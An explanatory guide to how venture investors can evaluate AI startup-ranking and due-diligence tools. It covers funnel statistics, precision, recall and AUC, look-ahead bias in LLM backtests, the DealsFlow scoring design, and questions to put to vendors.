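# Human Review of AI Tools That Rank Startups, Run Due Diligence and Advise on Financing

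## How startup investments are chosen and where AI tools enter

In venture capital, a professionally managed fund buys shares in young companies, usually in several rounds as a company grows. General partners run the fund and choose its investments, using money from investors called limited partners. Angel investors also buy shares in young companies, but with their own money and mostly on a smaller scale. Both funds and angels face far more candidates than they can examine, and they know little about each one because a company a few months old has hardly any accounts, customers or history.

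Software now does part of this work. A ranking tool scores startups or pitches and orders them to help an investor decide which to look at first. A due-diligence tool gathers and checks information about a company that an investor is considering, then drafts a report. Investors can also ask about price and contract terms using a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that can read documents and write answers, scores and reports. A human reviewer, who may be a partner in a large fund or an angel investor working alone, has to decide how far to rely on these tools. This includes deciding which tool to adopt, how low a score should rule a startup out, what to check in a report, and when to go against a recommendation. The investment process these tools are added to is much older than the software.

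### From a lead to a closed deal

The most detailed account of that process predates LLMs. *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms between November 2015 and March 2016. Their firms held 63% of US venture assets under management. The sample probably leans towards more successful investors, because graduates of three top business schools and alumni of the selective Kauffman Fellows program responded at rates of 19% to 37%, compared with 7% or less for people contacted through an industry association and a commercial database. The survey excludes angel investors, so its results describe only funds.

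An investment starts with sourcing, the search for companies to consider. In the survey, 31% of closed deals came through the investors' professional networks, 20% from other investors and 8% from companies already in the portfolio. Firms found another 28% through their own searches. In 10% of deals, the founder had approached the fund cold. The remaining 2% came from quantitative sourcing, the survey's term for analysing data from several sources to pick out promising companies.

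Then comes screening, the first sorting of candidates into those that get a closer look and those that do not. One person at the firm, often a junior one, considers the company and, if it looks promising, meets its management. If the interest survives the meeting, that person takes the company to the partners. Those that still look good go into due diligence, in which the firm calls references, studies the industry and compares the company with its peers. The investment committee, the group in a fund with formal authority to approve an investment, then decides. If the answer is yes, the fund offers a term sheet, a summary of the conditions on which it would invest, and lawyers turn an agreed term sheet into contracts. Gompers and colleagues asked firms how many companies reached each stage for every deal they closed, and averaged the answers:

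| Stage | Companies per closed deal |
|---|---|
| Considered by someone at the firm | 101 |
| Met by someone at the firm | 28 |
| Reviewed with the partners | 10 |
| Put through due diligence | 4.8 |
| Offered a term sheet | 1.7 |
| Closed | 1 |

Nearly three quarters of the candidates drop out before anyone at the firm has met the founders. Firms put more effort into the later stages. An average deal took 83 days to close, during which the firm spent 118 hours on due diligence and called ten references. Funds that invest only in very young companies spent 81 hours and called eight references, presumably because there is less to check, while late-stage funds spent 184 hours and called thirteen. The average firm had 14 employees, five of them senior investors. The two main kinds of software are aimed at different stages of this process. Ranking tools are meant to make the quick first cut more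 careful, and due-diligence tools are meant to shorten the slow work that follows.

When negotiating terms, the surveyed investors were flexible on dividends but rarely on valuation, board control or liquidation preferences (the rules on who gets paid first if someone buys the company). After the deal closes, the fund monitors the company and tries to help it. Of the respondents, 87% said they gave strategic guidance and 72% said they introduced the company to other investors.

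In the same survey, 47% of firms named the management team as the most important factor in choosing an investment, well ahead of the product, the market or the business model. And 44% said they often made investment decisions on gut feeling, while only 11% quantitatively analysed their past investments. A fund among the other 89% probably has no measure of its own judgment, so even if it finds out how well a tool picks investments, it may not know whether the tool chooses better than its staff.

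### Three kinds of tool

The label "AI" covers products that work quite differently. What goes in and what comes out tells a reviewer more than the label does.

The oldest kind is a statistical model trained on a company database. Its input is a row of facts about each company, such as date of incorporation, money raised, number of employees, job postings and web traffic. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its scores fit what happened to past companies. Given a new row, the model returns a number or raises an alert, usually without reasons. Many funds buy the data. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital*, an Oxford interview study by Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues (2026), lists Harmonic and Specter among the vendors whose data funds combine with public company registers and their own web scraping. Some funds then build their own predictive models and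 keep them private. Upstarts Media reported on one such tool, Fiber, which predicts founders' movements. The investor behind it said he could have launched it as a company but thought it was worth more as a private advantage.

The second kind is an LLM that grades pitches. It takes a pitch deck (the short set of slides founders use to present their company) and a list of criteria in ordinary language, and produces a score, often one per criterion, with written reasons. The investor doesn't have to train a model, so they can set this up in an afternoon with a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini. One investor quoted in *We asked top startup investors how they use AI* (2026) had built a 100-point scoring framework and ran every inbound opportunity through it to decide whether to take a first meeting. The framework gave particular weight to the Stanford ecosystem, the fit between founder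 and market, and early signs of exceptional achievement.

The framework in that example turns one investor's theory of what makes a good founder into points. A score of 80 means the startup matches the theory well, not that it has an 80% chance of success. Finding out how scores relate to success requires comparing past scores with what happened to the companies. A statistical model has at least been trained on past outcomes. The LLM's written reasons can make an untested score look reliable, because a fluent paragraph about founder-market fit reads like evidence whether or not founder-market fit predicts success.

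The third kind of tool is the agent, a program in which an LLM carries out a task over many steps, running searches, opening documents and using the results to choose the next step. The input can be as little as a company's name, and the output is a report. *A Multi-Agent Orchestration Framework for Venture Capital Due Diligence* (2026) describes a system that splits the job among several specialised agents. Search services supply current market information, and a separate module fetches official financial filings from the Greek business registry and extracts the figures. Its developers chose this design because an LLM working alone has no information from after its training ended and produces plausible statements that are false. Fetching the filings deals with the first problem and should reduce the second, but an agent can still misreport a document it has retrieved.

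*DealsFlow* (2026) presents another agent system, developed by Queen's University Belfast in partnership with Sapphire Capital Partners, an early-stage UK fund manager. The system searches the web and Companies House, the UK's company register. It is used for triage, so it belongs with the ranking tools as much as with the due-diligence tools. Its developers warn that founders about whom little has been published can lose out if a tool gives credit for public evidence. How much there is to find may depend on where founders live, their background and whom they know. When the agent finds nothing about a founder, that may not be evidence against them.

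Both of these systems come from research papers. Wharton's *GPT in the GP's Office* lists commercial products that venture capitalists said they were using or exploring, including AlphaSense, a market-intelligence platform that gathers broker research and earnings-call transcripts. Funds use platforms like this for research and may then draft in a general assistant. A fund can also use all three kinds of tool in sequence, with a statistical model to find companies, an LLM to grade their decks and an agent to write up the ones that pass. Errors early in this sequence are the hardest to notice, because the later tools never process the companies that the first one dropped.

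### What funds that use AI heavily report

Hellmann's group interviewed 30 people between May and December 2025, in video calls of 45 to 60 minutes, and coded the transcripts for recurring themes. The interviewees were partners and heads of data or engineering at venture capital firms that make substantial use of AI, most of them in Europe and North America. The researchers found them through public industry lists, direct approaches and referrals from other interviewees. They excluded angel investors and corporate funds, and they say their evidence describes early adopters and may not represent the industry. Several interviewees had also built the systems they were describing. The study is good evidence of what leading firms do, but it offers little evidence of whether the tools work, because it did not measure whether anyone's investments turned out better.

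Hellmann and colleagues found that firms set up their systems for finding startups in three ways. Some build everything themselves, including models that send an alert when a company starts hiring or shows other signs of momentum. Many small and mid-sized firms use vendors' platforms and set filters for region, sector and stage. A few pay a specialist studio to design and run a system for them. All three groups track much the same signals: new incorporations, changes in shareholder registers, job postings, web traffic, activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, and product launches. One firm's system narrows about 1,000 leads a week to a few dozen.

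For screening, most of the data-driven firms used scoring models with an explicit cut-off. Only startups that score above it are added to the firm's contact database for someone to review. Some firms reduce tens of thousands of companies to a few hundred this way, and one estimated that only the top 5 to 7% of teams get a partner's direct attention. The paper concludes that the software has become "gatekeeping infrastructure" between the deals a firm finds and the partners who might fund them.

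The interviews cannot establish whether that 5 to 7% is a fall, because they contain no earlier measurement. Saïd Business School, where the researchers work, nevertheless announced in a press release that the study had found fewer startups now receive direct partner attention. The nearest earlier figure comes from the survey by Gompers and colleagues, in which partners reviewed ten companies in 101, but those 101 were all companies that a person had considered. Software that scans registers and websites takes in thousands of firms that no investor would otherwise have heard of, so the percentage of startups reaching a partner can shrink while the number stays level or grows. The first cut has clearly passed to software, whereas in 2016 someone at the firm had at least glanced at a company before rejecting it.

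The interviewees also acknowledged that a score reflects a firm's choices. Some firms deliberately let more weak companies through to avoid filtering out unusual founders, while others relied on performance data, especially for companies old enough to have it. Several gave less weight to a founder's education and more to career progress and evidence of execution. Others awarded points for seniority, having previously sold a company, and having well-regarded backers. One quantitative fund dropped founder data as too noisy and used the track record of the startup's earlier investors instead. The same founder could therefore score well at one fund and fall below the cut-off at another before speaking to anyone at either.

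Later in the process, the software plays a smaller part in the decision. In due diligence, firms use it to make call transcripts and contracts searchable, turn revenue sheets into standard metrics and draft sections of memos. For deal terms, it retrieves old term sheets for comparison and flags missing clauses. After the investment, it collects figures from portfolio companies' reports. All but very few of the firms kept their investment committees human.

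### How many funds use such tools

No source without a commercial interest has published a good 2026 figure for venture capital as a whole. The closest figure comes from a survey of private equity, the wider industry of funds that buy stakes in private companies, most of them older than startups. PostTrade 360's *AI finds its foothold in private equity but mostly in due diligence* reports that just under one in four general partners told S&P Global Market Intelligence, for its 2026 outlook, that they had somewhat or fully integrated AI into due diligence. About 27% called it effective at creating value there, the best rating for any part of their operations. For deal sourcing, valuation and portfolio monitoring, majorities reported only partial integration or none. S&P also has a commercial interest, since it sells data to investment funds, but it gains little from reporting a low figure.

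Companies that sell software to venture investors publish much higher numbers. Affinity's *10 AI tools transforming venture capital in 2026* reports that 82% of firms use AI for deal-sourcing research and 85% of dealmakers automate daily tasks with it, based on a survey of nearly 300 people in private capital. Customers and enthusiasts may be more likely to answer a vendor's survey, but much of the gap between 82% and S&P's results could come from what the surveys asked. An associate who asks a chatbot about a market before a call is using AI for sourcing research, even if her firm has not integrated any AI tools.

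Academic surveys have no sales motive, but few investors reply to them. For *Artificial Intelligence in Venture Capital operations*, Ronco and Barontini (2024) sent a questionnaire to 458 European venture capitalists and got 31 answers, 23 of them from funds that place at least half of their investments in Italy. Adoption among those 31 had risen markedly since 2022, and screening was the most common use. *Data-Driven Venture Capital* (2026) draws on 15 professionals from Turkey, Lithuania and neighbouring countries. The surveys also differ on where AI is used most. Due diligence came first among S&P's respondents and in a survey by PitchBook (2025), another data seller, and the Web Summit conference, in which 34% of investors used AI to summarise due-diligence material and 26% to identify deals. The evidence suggests that casual use is now common but that only a minority of funds have built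 AI into a formal step of the process. The heavy users in the Oxford interviews would be a fraction of that minority.

### Four measures of a ranking

Sellers and researchers use a handful of statistics to describe how well a ranking tool works, and a reviewer needs four of them. Suppose ten startups pitch to an investor. A tool ranks all ten on the day they pitch, and the investor meets the top four. Years later, two of the ten have succeeded, the ones the tool ranked first and fifth.

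The base rate is the share of all candidates that succeed, here 2 in 10, or 20%. Precision is the share of selected startups that succeed. The investor met four companies and one succeeded, so precision is 25%. Recall is the share of all successes that the tool selected, here one of two, or 50%.

Precision and recall depend on how many companies the investor meets. If she had met five instead of four, she would have met both successes, and recall would have been 100% and precision 40%. AUC ("area under the curve") doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Two successes and eight failures make 16 pairs of one success and one failure. The success in first place ranks above all eight failures, and the one in fifth place ranks above five. The success therefore ranks higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, which gives an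 AUC of about 0.81. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Whether a tool with an AUC of 0.81 is useful depends heavily on the base rate. If the tool still selects half of the successes and three in eight of the failures, as before, but only 1% of candidates succeed, then out of 1,000 startups it selects 5 of the 10 successes and about 371 of the 990 failures. Its precision is now 5 in 376, or 1.3%, barely better than the 1% expected from random selection, while its recall is still 50% and its AUC still 0.81. A stricter cut-off might do better, but an investor cannot tell from the AUC alone. To judge the tool, the investor also needs to know the base rate in the test and how many startups they can actually meet.

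All four measures also give every success equal weight and take the definition of success as given. Venture investors would dispute both, since a fund's profit can depend on one or two companies, and it is much easier to predict whether a startup will raise another round within two years than whether the investment in it will earn back the whole fund.

### The reviewer's two questions

Even if a tool has excellent scores, a reviewer still has to find out whether the fund makes better decisions with it than without it. An accurate ranking does little good if the partners accept it without enough checking (automation bias) or dismiss it because a machine produced it (algorithm aversion). The reviewer needs to compare the investors' decisions with the tool to the same investors' decisions before they had it, but the 2016 survey suggests that few funds have kept the records to do this.

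Screening by score also makes it harder to say who answers for a decision. Interviewees told Hellmann and colleagues that limited partners put their money behind general partners, not models, and expect reasoning they can trace. Responsibility is clear when a partner has read the file and signed the memo. It is less clear when a startup scored just below the cut-off, was never read by anybody, and went on to succeed elsewhere. Whoever chose the cut-off turned down every startup below it, including that one, perhaps months before any of them applied.

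## Testing a ranking tool before relying on it

A fund can test a ranking tool on decisions it has already made. For example, it can give the tool the applications it received in 2016, with only the information it had then, and compare the scores with how the companies turned out. Investors call this a backtest. It is much cheaper and faster than investing on the tool's advice and waiting eight years for the results, but most of the mistakes a tester can make will make the tool look better than it is.

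The tester first has to decide what counts as success. They then fix the date of each decision and remove any information that became known later. They also need to compare the tool with a simple method and allow the companies enough time to succeed or fail. Because successes are rare, they should report the result with a margin of error.

### Choosing the outcome

Researchers define startup success in very different ways. *CrunchLLM* (Sadia and Cheng, 2025) counts a startup as successful if it has gone public or been acquired at any price. *Beyond Isolated Investor* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2025) counts it as successful if it raises another round within a year of the first. A tool can be good at predicting one of these outcomes and useless at predicting the other. Whether a startup raises its next round depends partly on other investors' preferences, so a forecast of it is more useful to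 an angel who worries about a company running out of money than to a fund that needs one enormous winner.

*Predicting Business Angel Early-Stage Decision Making Using AI* (Katcharovski and Maxwell, 2025) uses an outcome even further from a company's success, which is whether a founder got a deal on *Shark Tank*, a US television show in which founders ask a panel of investors for money. An LLM read transcripts of 600 pitches and graded each on eight factors, including barriers to entry, market size and financial expectations. A statistical model then predicted the outcome from some of the grades, the amount of money requested and the share of the company on offer. The best version correctly predicted the outcome of 51 of 60 test pitches, or 85%.

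Even as a forecast of deals, that figure has to be compared with a simple baseline. Two thirds of the pitches in the dataset ended in a deal, so always guessing "deal" would be right about 66% of the time on a similar mix. With only 60 test pitches, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 92%. Two versions that used all eight factors scored 75% and 78%. The LLM may also have read how some of the episodes ended, since they are public.

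The larger problem is that a tool that predicted the panel's grades perfectly would also repeat all of the panel's mistakes. Such a tool could still help founders rehearse a pitch, and the researchers offer theirs, Expitch, to founders and teachers. But agreement with the panel doesn't show an investor which companies will do well. There is some evidence that the grading framework can predict this, since Katcharovski and Maxwell cite an earlier study in which it predicted the success of 561 ventures five years later with 81% accuracy. However, that result came from the original assessments, and the LLM's grades haven't been tested against later outcomes. They have matched only the average grade of three trained students on 31 pitches. In a thesis on the same project, Katcharovski reports that the human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.465.

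In *Generative AI-powered venture screening*, Vismara, Latifi and colleagues deliberately avoided using company outcomes for the most part. Money and help from a venture fund make a company more likely to succeed, so its later success partly measures what its investors did for it. The researchers built an LLM agent that takes an investment idea and searches a database for companies that fit it. The database contains 61,814 early-stage companies from the records of Freigeist Capital, a German venture firm that employs one of the researchers, Alexander Pass. They report that the agent works 537 times faster than a human analyst. This figure compares the agent's measured average of 13.4 seconds over 67 searches with an assumed two hours for the analyst, which the researchers based on older literature and their own estimates.

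Quality was measured by how neatly the selected companies fell into groups. On the Silhouette score, which is high when companies resemble their own group more than the neighbouring one, the agent got 0.35 and Freigeist's analysts 0.37. On the Calinski-Harabasz index, which is high when groups are far apart relative to the spread inside them, the agent got 14.3 and the analysts 8.4. Neither score measures whether the companies are good, since a perfectly sorted group of robotics companies could consist entirely of bad ones. The comparison may also favour the agent, because the agent searches using numerical summaries of the company descriptions, and the scores are presumably calculated from the same summaries.

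In a secondary check on outcomes, Vismara and colleagues looked at 9,911 companies that Freigeist screened in late 2023. They counted a company as surviving if its website responded on 12 April 2025. Selection by the agent was associated with about 1.9 times the odds of survival, and selection by a human analyst with about 1.2 times. For raising money in the same period, the figures were about 1.5 times for the agent and 2.0 for the analysts, though the difference between them could be due to chance. This check is the part of the paper that bears on whether the tool finds good companies, and it covers less than 18 months.

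### VCBench and the share of successes

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark, comes closer to testing what a fund wants to know. It contains 9,000 profiles of founders, most of whom started US companies between 2010 and 2018. A founder counts as a success if the company sold or went public at a valuation above $500 million, or raised more than $500 million. A founder counts as a failure if the company raised between $100,000 and $4 million at the start and had no sale, listing or substantial further funding within eight years. The model predicts success or failure from an anonymous summary of the founder's education, jobs and earlier exits. The summary names the industry but includes nothing about the product.

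Chen and colleagues estimate that 1.9% of startups clear this bar, so an investor who backed every startup in the market would have a precision of 1.9%. Y Combinator, a programme that funds and coaches very young startups, reaches 3.2%, or 1.7 times the market rate. Top-tier venture firms reach 5.6%, or 2.9 times the market rate, which means about 94 in 100 of the startups they back fall short.

The researchers tested nine LLMs. GPT-4o did best on F0.5, a combined score that gives precision twice the weight of recall. Sorted by recall, the results show how much of it the more precise models gave up:

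| Model | Recall | Precision | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.1% | 12.6% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.0% | 17.2% | 20.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 48.6% | 16.9% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4o | 16.2% | 29.1% | 25.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.1% | 29.5% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.4% | 37.6% | 22.1% |
| o3 | 7.0% | 42.4% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 53.7% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.0% | 59.1% | 11.8% |

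DeepSeek-V3 has the highest precision in the table, but it picked very few founders. Chen and colleagues split the founders into six groups, and the results for each group imply that the model chose about 42 of the 9,000 founders, and that 24 of those it chose had succeeded. It chose nobody in one group, and its precision in the other five ranged from 42% to 83%.

These precision figures can't be compared directly with the top-tier firms' 5.6%, because 9% of the founders in VCBench are successes, nearly five times the market's 1.9%. The researchers raised the share to get more stable results. To compare the models with human investors, they scaled the human figures up in proportion, but they warn that precision does not really scale that way. A correct conversion uses the rates at which a model flags successes and failures. GPT-4o flagged 16.2% of the successes and about 3.9% of the failures.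 Among 10,000 founders at the market's 1.9% success rate, it would flag about 31 of the 190 successes and 380 of the 9,810 failures, for a precision of about 7.5%.

That is still above 5.6%, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o invests better than a top firm. A fund chooses among the deals that reach it and has to persuade founders to take its money. The two definitions also seem to leave out companies in between, such as one that sold for $80 million. Many real applicants end up in that middle group, and their founders may be much harder to distinguish from the founders of big successes. Chen and colleagues add that a company founded in 2017 had less time to succeed than one founded in 2012, so some companies counted as failures may still succeed.

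All nine models are now old, and the paper's May 2026 revision still lists only those nine. *Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* (2026), a preprint from the same month, describes the public leaderboard as dominated by LLMs but tries to match them with a simpler method. The nearest evidence on models released in 2026 comes from a different benchmark.

### A simple method to beat

*PHBench* (2026) uses data from launches on Product Hunt, a website where companies present new products, to predict which startups will raise a Series A, usually the first large round after seed funding. The simple baseline is a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. The regression had an AUC of 0.825, compared with 0.725 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.713 for Gemini 3 Flash. The best specially trained model reached 0.840, slightly above the regression.

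The LLMs received only anonymous numbers and no text in this test, so it is weak evidence of how well they would judge a pitch deck. The methods might also compare differently for an investor who only has time for the top of the list. Six of Gemini 3 Flash's top 50 companies raised a Series A, compared with five of the regression's and two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, though one company more or less could change that order.

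Calling every founder in VCBench a success gives a recall of 100%, a precision of 9% and an F0.5 of 11.0%, close to DeepSeek-V3's 11.8%. A buyer who sees a score that combines precision and recall should work out what a tool would score by calling every founder a success.

The rival also has to get the same information as the tool. VCBench supplies each profile as a paragraph and as a set of data fields. *When Career Data Runs Out* (2026) points out that the paragraph, which most earlier work used, loses some of what is in the fields. For example, an empty field for earlier stock-market listings disappears from the text. If the regression gets the fields and the LLM gets the paragraph, the comparison partly measures the effect of that lost information.

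### Keeping later information out

Look-ahead bias gets into a test most easily through the data. Sadia and Cheng report more than 80% accuracy for CrunchLLM, using data downloaded from the startup database Crunchbase on 11 June 2025. The inputs include the total capital a company has raised, the number of its funding rounds and investors, and its age at the time of the study. The researchers do not appear to have limited these inputs to what was known on a fixed decision date. A company that went public in 2021 may have raised hundreds of millions by then, but an investor who met it as a two-person team in 2014 could not have known that. The accuracy figure is therefore of very little use to an early-stage investor. The model's written reasons don't help either, because the researchers trained it on template explanations that matched the known outcome, such as citing strong funding when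 a company had succeeded.

Testing a ranking tool properly can mean discarding most of the data. *DIALECTIC* (2026), which evaluates startups with several LLM agents, kept only companies with complete data that met strict limits on dates. That removed more than 90% of the companies and left 259. Even then, later information could have leaked into the test, because all the data came from a single copy of Crunchbase from January 2022. Liu and colleagues trained their system on companies from before September 2021 and tested it on later ones. A split like this prevents leakage only in the parts of a system that the researchers train themselves, because the LLM inside may have been trained on data from years after the split.

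An LLM learns by predicting the next word in large amounts of text, much of it written after the events it describes. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of a July 2020 headline about Kodak's share price tripling after a government loan. News from that month reports the loan and the jump together, so a model trained on it may only be recalling the rise when it "predicts" one. Similarly, a model trained on hundreds of articles about a startup's stock-market listing will rate a description of the young company highly without any insight into its early prospects.

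The size of the effect is easier to measure in the stock market than in startups. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares stock forecasts from models trained on text up to fixed dates with those from models that had also seen later text. The later text raised the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, from 3.20 to 3.65 for one version and from 0.86 to 1.46 for another model, although one family of models showed no such gain.

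Chen and colleagues tested whether hiding names stops models from recognizing founders, by asking two models to identify 300 successful ones. With only the founder's name hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search identified 77% of them, and DeepSeek-R1 without search identified 17%. The researchers then removed company and school names, locations and dates as well, replacing each university with its world ranking and each job's dates with a rough length. The rates fell to 15% and 1.3%. So hiding the name alone does little against a tool that can search the web. Hiding nearly all specific details works much better, but an investor would want to know some of them.

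Success also makes a founder easier to recognise. In small trials, the models were about a third as likely to identify unsuccessful founders as successful ones, so recognition itself suggests that a founder did well. When the researchers restored the names of schools and employers, GPT-4o's precision rose from 29.1% to 45.8% and o3's recall from 7.0% to 20.6%. The richer information could explain some of these gains, but Chen and colleagues suspect that recognition explains more.

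A reviewer can test directly whether a tool's LLM remembers what happened to a company. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* describes asking whether a named company's capital spending rose in a given quarter, with no other information. A model with no training data from that period should have no firm answer. For startups, the reviewer can give the LLM a company's name and founding year and ask what happened to it. This is worth doing even if the vendor states when the model's training data ends, because *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) reports a sign of leakage around the training cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

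The only complete solution is to score companies before anyone knows how they will turn out. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested models on Kickstarter crowdfunding projects that had launched after the models' training ended and were still raising money. The models received summaries of about 500 words that left out the venture's name and the amount raised so far. *YC Bench* (2026) runs a live test on new groups of Y Combinator startups. The drawback is having to wait for results. A Kickstarter campaign ends within weeks, but a company can take eight years to meet VCBench's definition of success.

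### How DealsFlow arrives at a score

*DealsFlow*, the Belfast triage system, is worth examining in detail because its developers published both the scoring rules and a backtest on a real fund's investments. They also list most of the ways the backtest could mislead. They are not neutral, since some of them work for Sapphire Capital Partners, which uses the tool, supplied the data and owns the code jointly with the university.

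The LLM reads the pitch deck and the evidence the system has collected, then scores six categories from 0 to 100. Ordinary code then calculates a weighted average, with weights of 2.0 for founders, 1.0 for vision and 1.5 for each of the other four categories. The fund's investment committee agreed on these weights in advance.

Before averaging, the code can cap scores in the four factual categories: market, financials, traction (signs of real demand) and differentiation. A category that the LLM marks as having no support outside the deck can score at most 78 for an early-stage company, 70 if the stage is unclear and 60 for a later-stage one. A web page or an entry at Companies House lifts the cap.

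Then the same LLM looks at the scores and evidence a second time, as a sceptic, and proposes changes. The code accepts only reductions, of at most 20 points per category. An invented early-stage company with outside evidence only for its market shows how this works:

| Category | Weight | LLM's score | After the cap | After the second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 1.0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Market | 1.5 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
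| Financials | 1.5 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Founders | 2.0 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Traction | 1.5 | 90 | 78 | 58 |
| Differentiation | 1.5 | 80 | 78 | 78 |
| **Weighted average** | | **82.8** | **80.4** | **77.1** |

In this example, the sceptic's output cut the traction score to 50, but the code limited the cut to 58. The output also raised the founders' score to 90, but the code did not apply the increase. This design makes it hard for a company to get a very high score from exaggerated claims in its deck. An early-stage company with no outside evidence can score at most 85.3, and only with perfect marks for vision and founders.

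### What the DealsFlow backtest found

Sapphire supplied records of 243 investments from September 2015 to April 2026, valued on 8 July 2026. It had written off 47 of them. Before testing the tool, the developers tried to identify the write-offs using only the year of investment and got an AUC of 0.72.

The year of investment predicts write-offs because companies take time to fail, not because it measures their quality. None of the 73 investments from the last two years was a write-off, and the fund still valued 81% of them at exactly what it had paid. A score that recorded only whether an investment was less than two years old would have an AUC of 0.69. If one of the 47 write-offs is paired at random with one of the other 196 companies, the other company is a recent investment, and so scores higher, in 37% of pairs. The remaining pairs are ties, which count as half. Any tool that happened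 to prefer newer companies would therefore look skilled on this data.

The developers therefore used only the 142 investments that were at least three years old, including 43 write-offs and 22 companies worth more than twice what the fund had put in. They used rank correlation to compare each method's scores with the value multiple, which is the money returned plus the estimated value of the remaining shares, divided by the money invested. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores put the companies in exactly the order of their multiples, and 0 would mean no relation. They also used the AUC, which measures how well a method separates write-offs from the rest. The year of investment had an AUC of 0.45, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

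| Method | Rank correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Full DealsFlow system | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| LLM without the cap or the second pass | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Regression on sector, stage and first investment | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Share of factual categories with outside evidence | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Size of the fund's first investment | 0.03 | 0.51 |

The safeguards probably made a small difference. The correlation was 0.07 higher than with the plain LLM, with a 95% interval for the gain from 0.035 to 0.105. Nearly all of the gain came from the second pass, and the cap alone left the correlation at 0.38. The developers did not test whether the second pass helps because it can only lower scores, or whether any second pass would help as much.

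It is less clear whether DealsFlow beats the regression. The full system's interval is 0.32 to 0.57 for the correlation and 0.62 to 0.79 for the AUC. The regression's intervals overlap with both, and the developers did not test the difference directly, so they don't claim that there is one. A fund could run this regression from a spreadsheet with three columns. The order in the lower part of DealsFlow's ranking also means little, because the median score was 65.2 for write-offs and 65.0 for companies that had lost value without failing completely. The best companies had a higher median score of 78.6.

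Hindsight may have influenced all of these LLM results. The deck was the original one, but the web search had no date limit, and Companies House returned each company's current status, which could reveal that a company had since dissolved. The LLM, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, has a stated training cutoff of 18 May 2026, after most of the outcomes. Companies that ended up worth more than twice the investment had outside evidence for 64% of their factual categories, compared with 38% for write-offs. The developers say they can't tell whether the successful companies already had real customers and press when they applied or the articles appeared after they succeeded.

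Even with perfect dates, the test would not measure how well DealsFlow screens applicants, because Sapphire's analysts and committee had already approved all 243 companies and nobody recorded what happened to the applicants they rejected. This is a form of survivorship bias, in which a sample contains only cases that passed an earlier selection. It may well make DealsFlow's task harder, since the hopeless applications are missing. But it also means that nobody can calculate the tool's recall among applicants or say how many good companies it would have turned away. The developers therefore claim only that the score ranks funded companies better than chance.

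The test has two smaller gaps that matter to anyone who wants to copy the system. Each company went through each version only once, so nobody knows how much its score would change on a second run. The data and code are also private, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

### What to ask a vendor for

A buyer can ask the vendor for the following before a trial starts, and a vendor who has tested the tool properly should already have most of it.

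- **The outcome and the counts.** What counted as success, how many companies were in the test, and how many of them succeeded. At the market rate in VCBench, a test on 1,000 startups contains only 19 successes, which is too few for fine comparisons between tools.
- **A date for every input.** Funding totals, headcounts, registry entries and web pages are the likeliest to come from after the decision. The buyer can pick ten companies and check them.
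- **The exact LLM and its training cutoff,** with separate results for companies whose outcomes came later. If there are too few of those, the vendor should show what the model says about the test companies when it gets only their names.
- **Results by year of investment,** including how well the year alone predicts the outcome.
- **Two cheap rivals on the same companies.** One is a regression on a few basic fields. The other is a general LLM with a one-page prompt, which the fund could set up itself. The vendor should give the difference from each, with an interval.
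- **Precision at the fund's own capacity.** For partners who can meet 50 companies a year, this is the share of successes in the top 50, at a realistic base rate.
- **Repeat scores.** The same 20 decks, each scored five times, will show whether a gap of three points means anything.
- **Who ran the test,** who paid for it, and whether they own or sell the tool.

The buyer should then ask to run the tool on its own old applications, including the ones it rejected. If the vendor can't provide all of this, the buyer should at least insist on the dates, because later information can inflate every other number on the list.

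## Setting the cut-off and reviewing rejected startups

A backtest can show how well a tool ranks startups, but the fund still has to decide how far down the list someone will read. This cut-off removes more companies than any other step, and it gets the least human review. A partner will probably spot a weak startup within an hour of meeting its founders. But nobody at the fund opens the deck of a startup the tool rejects, so the fund's records will never show that rejecting a strong one was a mistake.

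The people Hellmann and colleagues interviewed said automatic filters can be too conservative, or can systematically exclude unusual founders, when a company is so young that there is little to score. The problem can also grow over time if a fund retrains its tool on its own deals, because the new version learns only from companies that the old version let through.

### The price of reading further down the list

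Suppose a fund receives 1,000 applications, and 20 of those startups would eventually succeed. The tool passes 100 applications to a human, including 12 of the 20, so its precision is 12% and its recall is 60%. The other 8 are among the 900 rejected startups.

The fund could lower the cut-off and review more startups. The benefit depends on where the 8 successes rank. The table below assumes that they become rarer further down the list, as they should if the scores help predict success, and that a first look takes ten minutes.

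| Applications read | Successes among them | Reading time | Extra hours per extra success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 12 | 17 hours | 1.4 |
| Top 200 | 15 | 33 hours | 5.6 |
| Top 400 | 18 | 67 hours | 11 |
| All 1,000 | 20 | 167 hours | 50 |

Fifty hours is little time to spend on finding a company that might pay back the whole fund. But the table shows how many future successes a person would read about, and a person who spends ten minutes on one will often turn it down. The hours also depend heavily on how careful the first look is. At the two hours per startup that Vismara and colleagues assumed for a human analyst, reading all 1,000 applications would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's work.

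A fund has three main ways to use the scores. The first is to let the tool rank the applications without rejecting any, and have people read from the top until they run out of time. Partners can still look further down the list, but the cut-off depends on how busy the reviewers are rather than on anyone's decision, so a startup ranked 90th might be read only in a quiet week.

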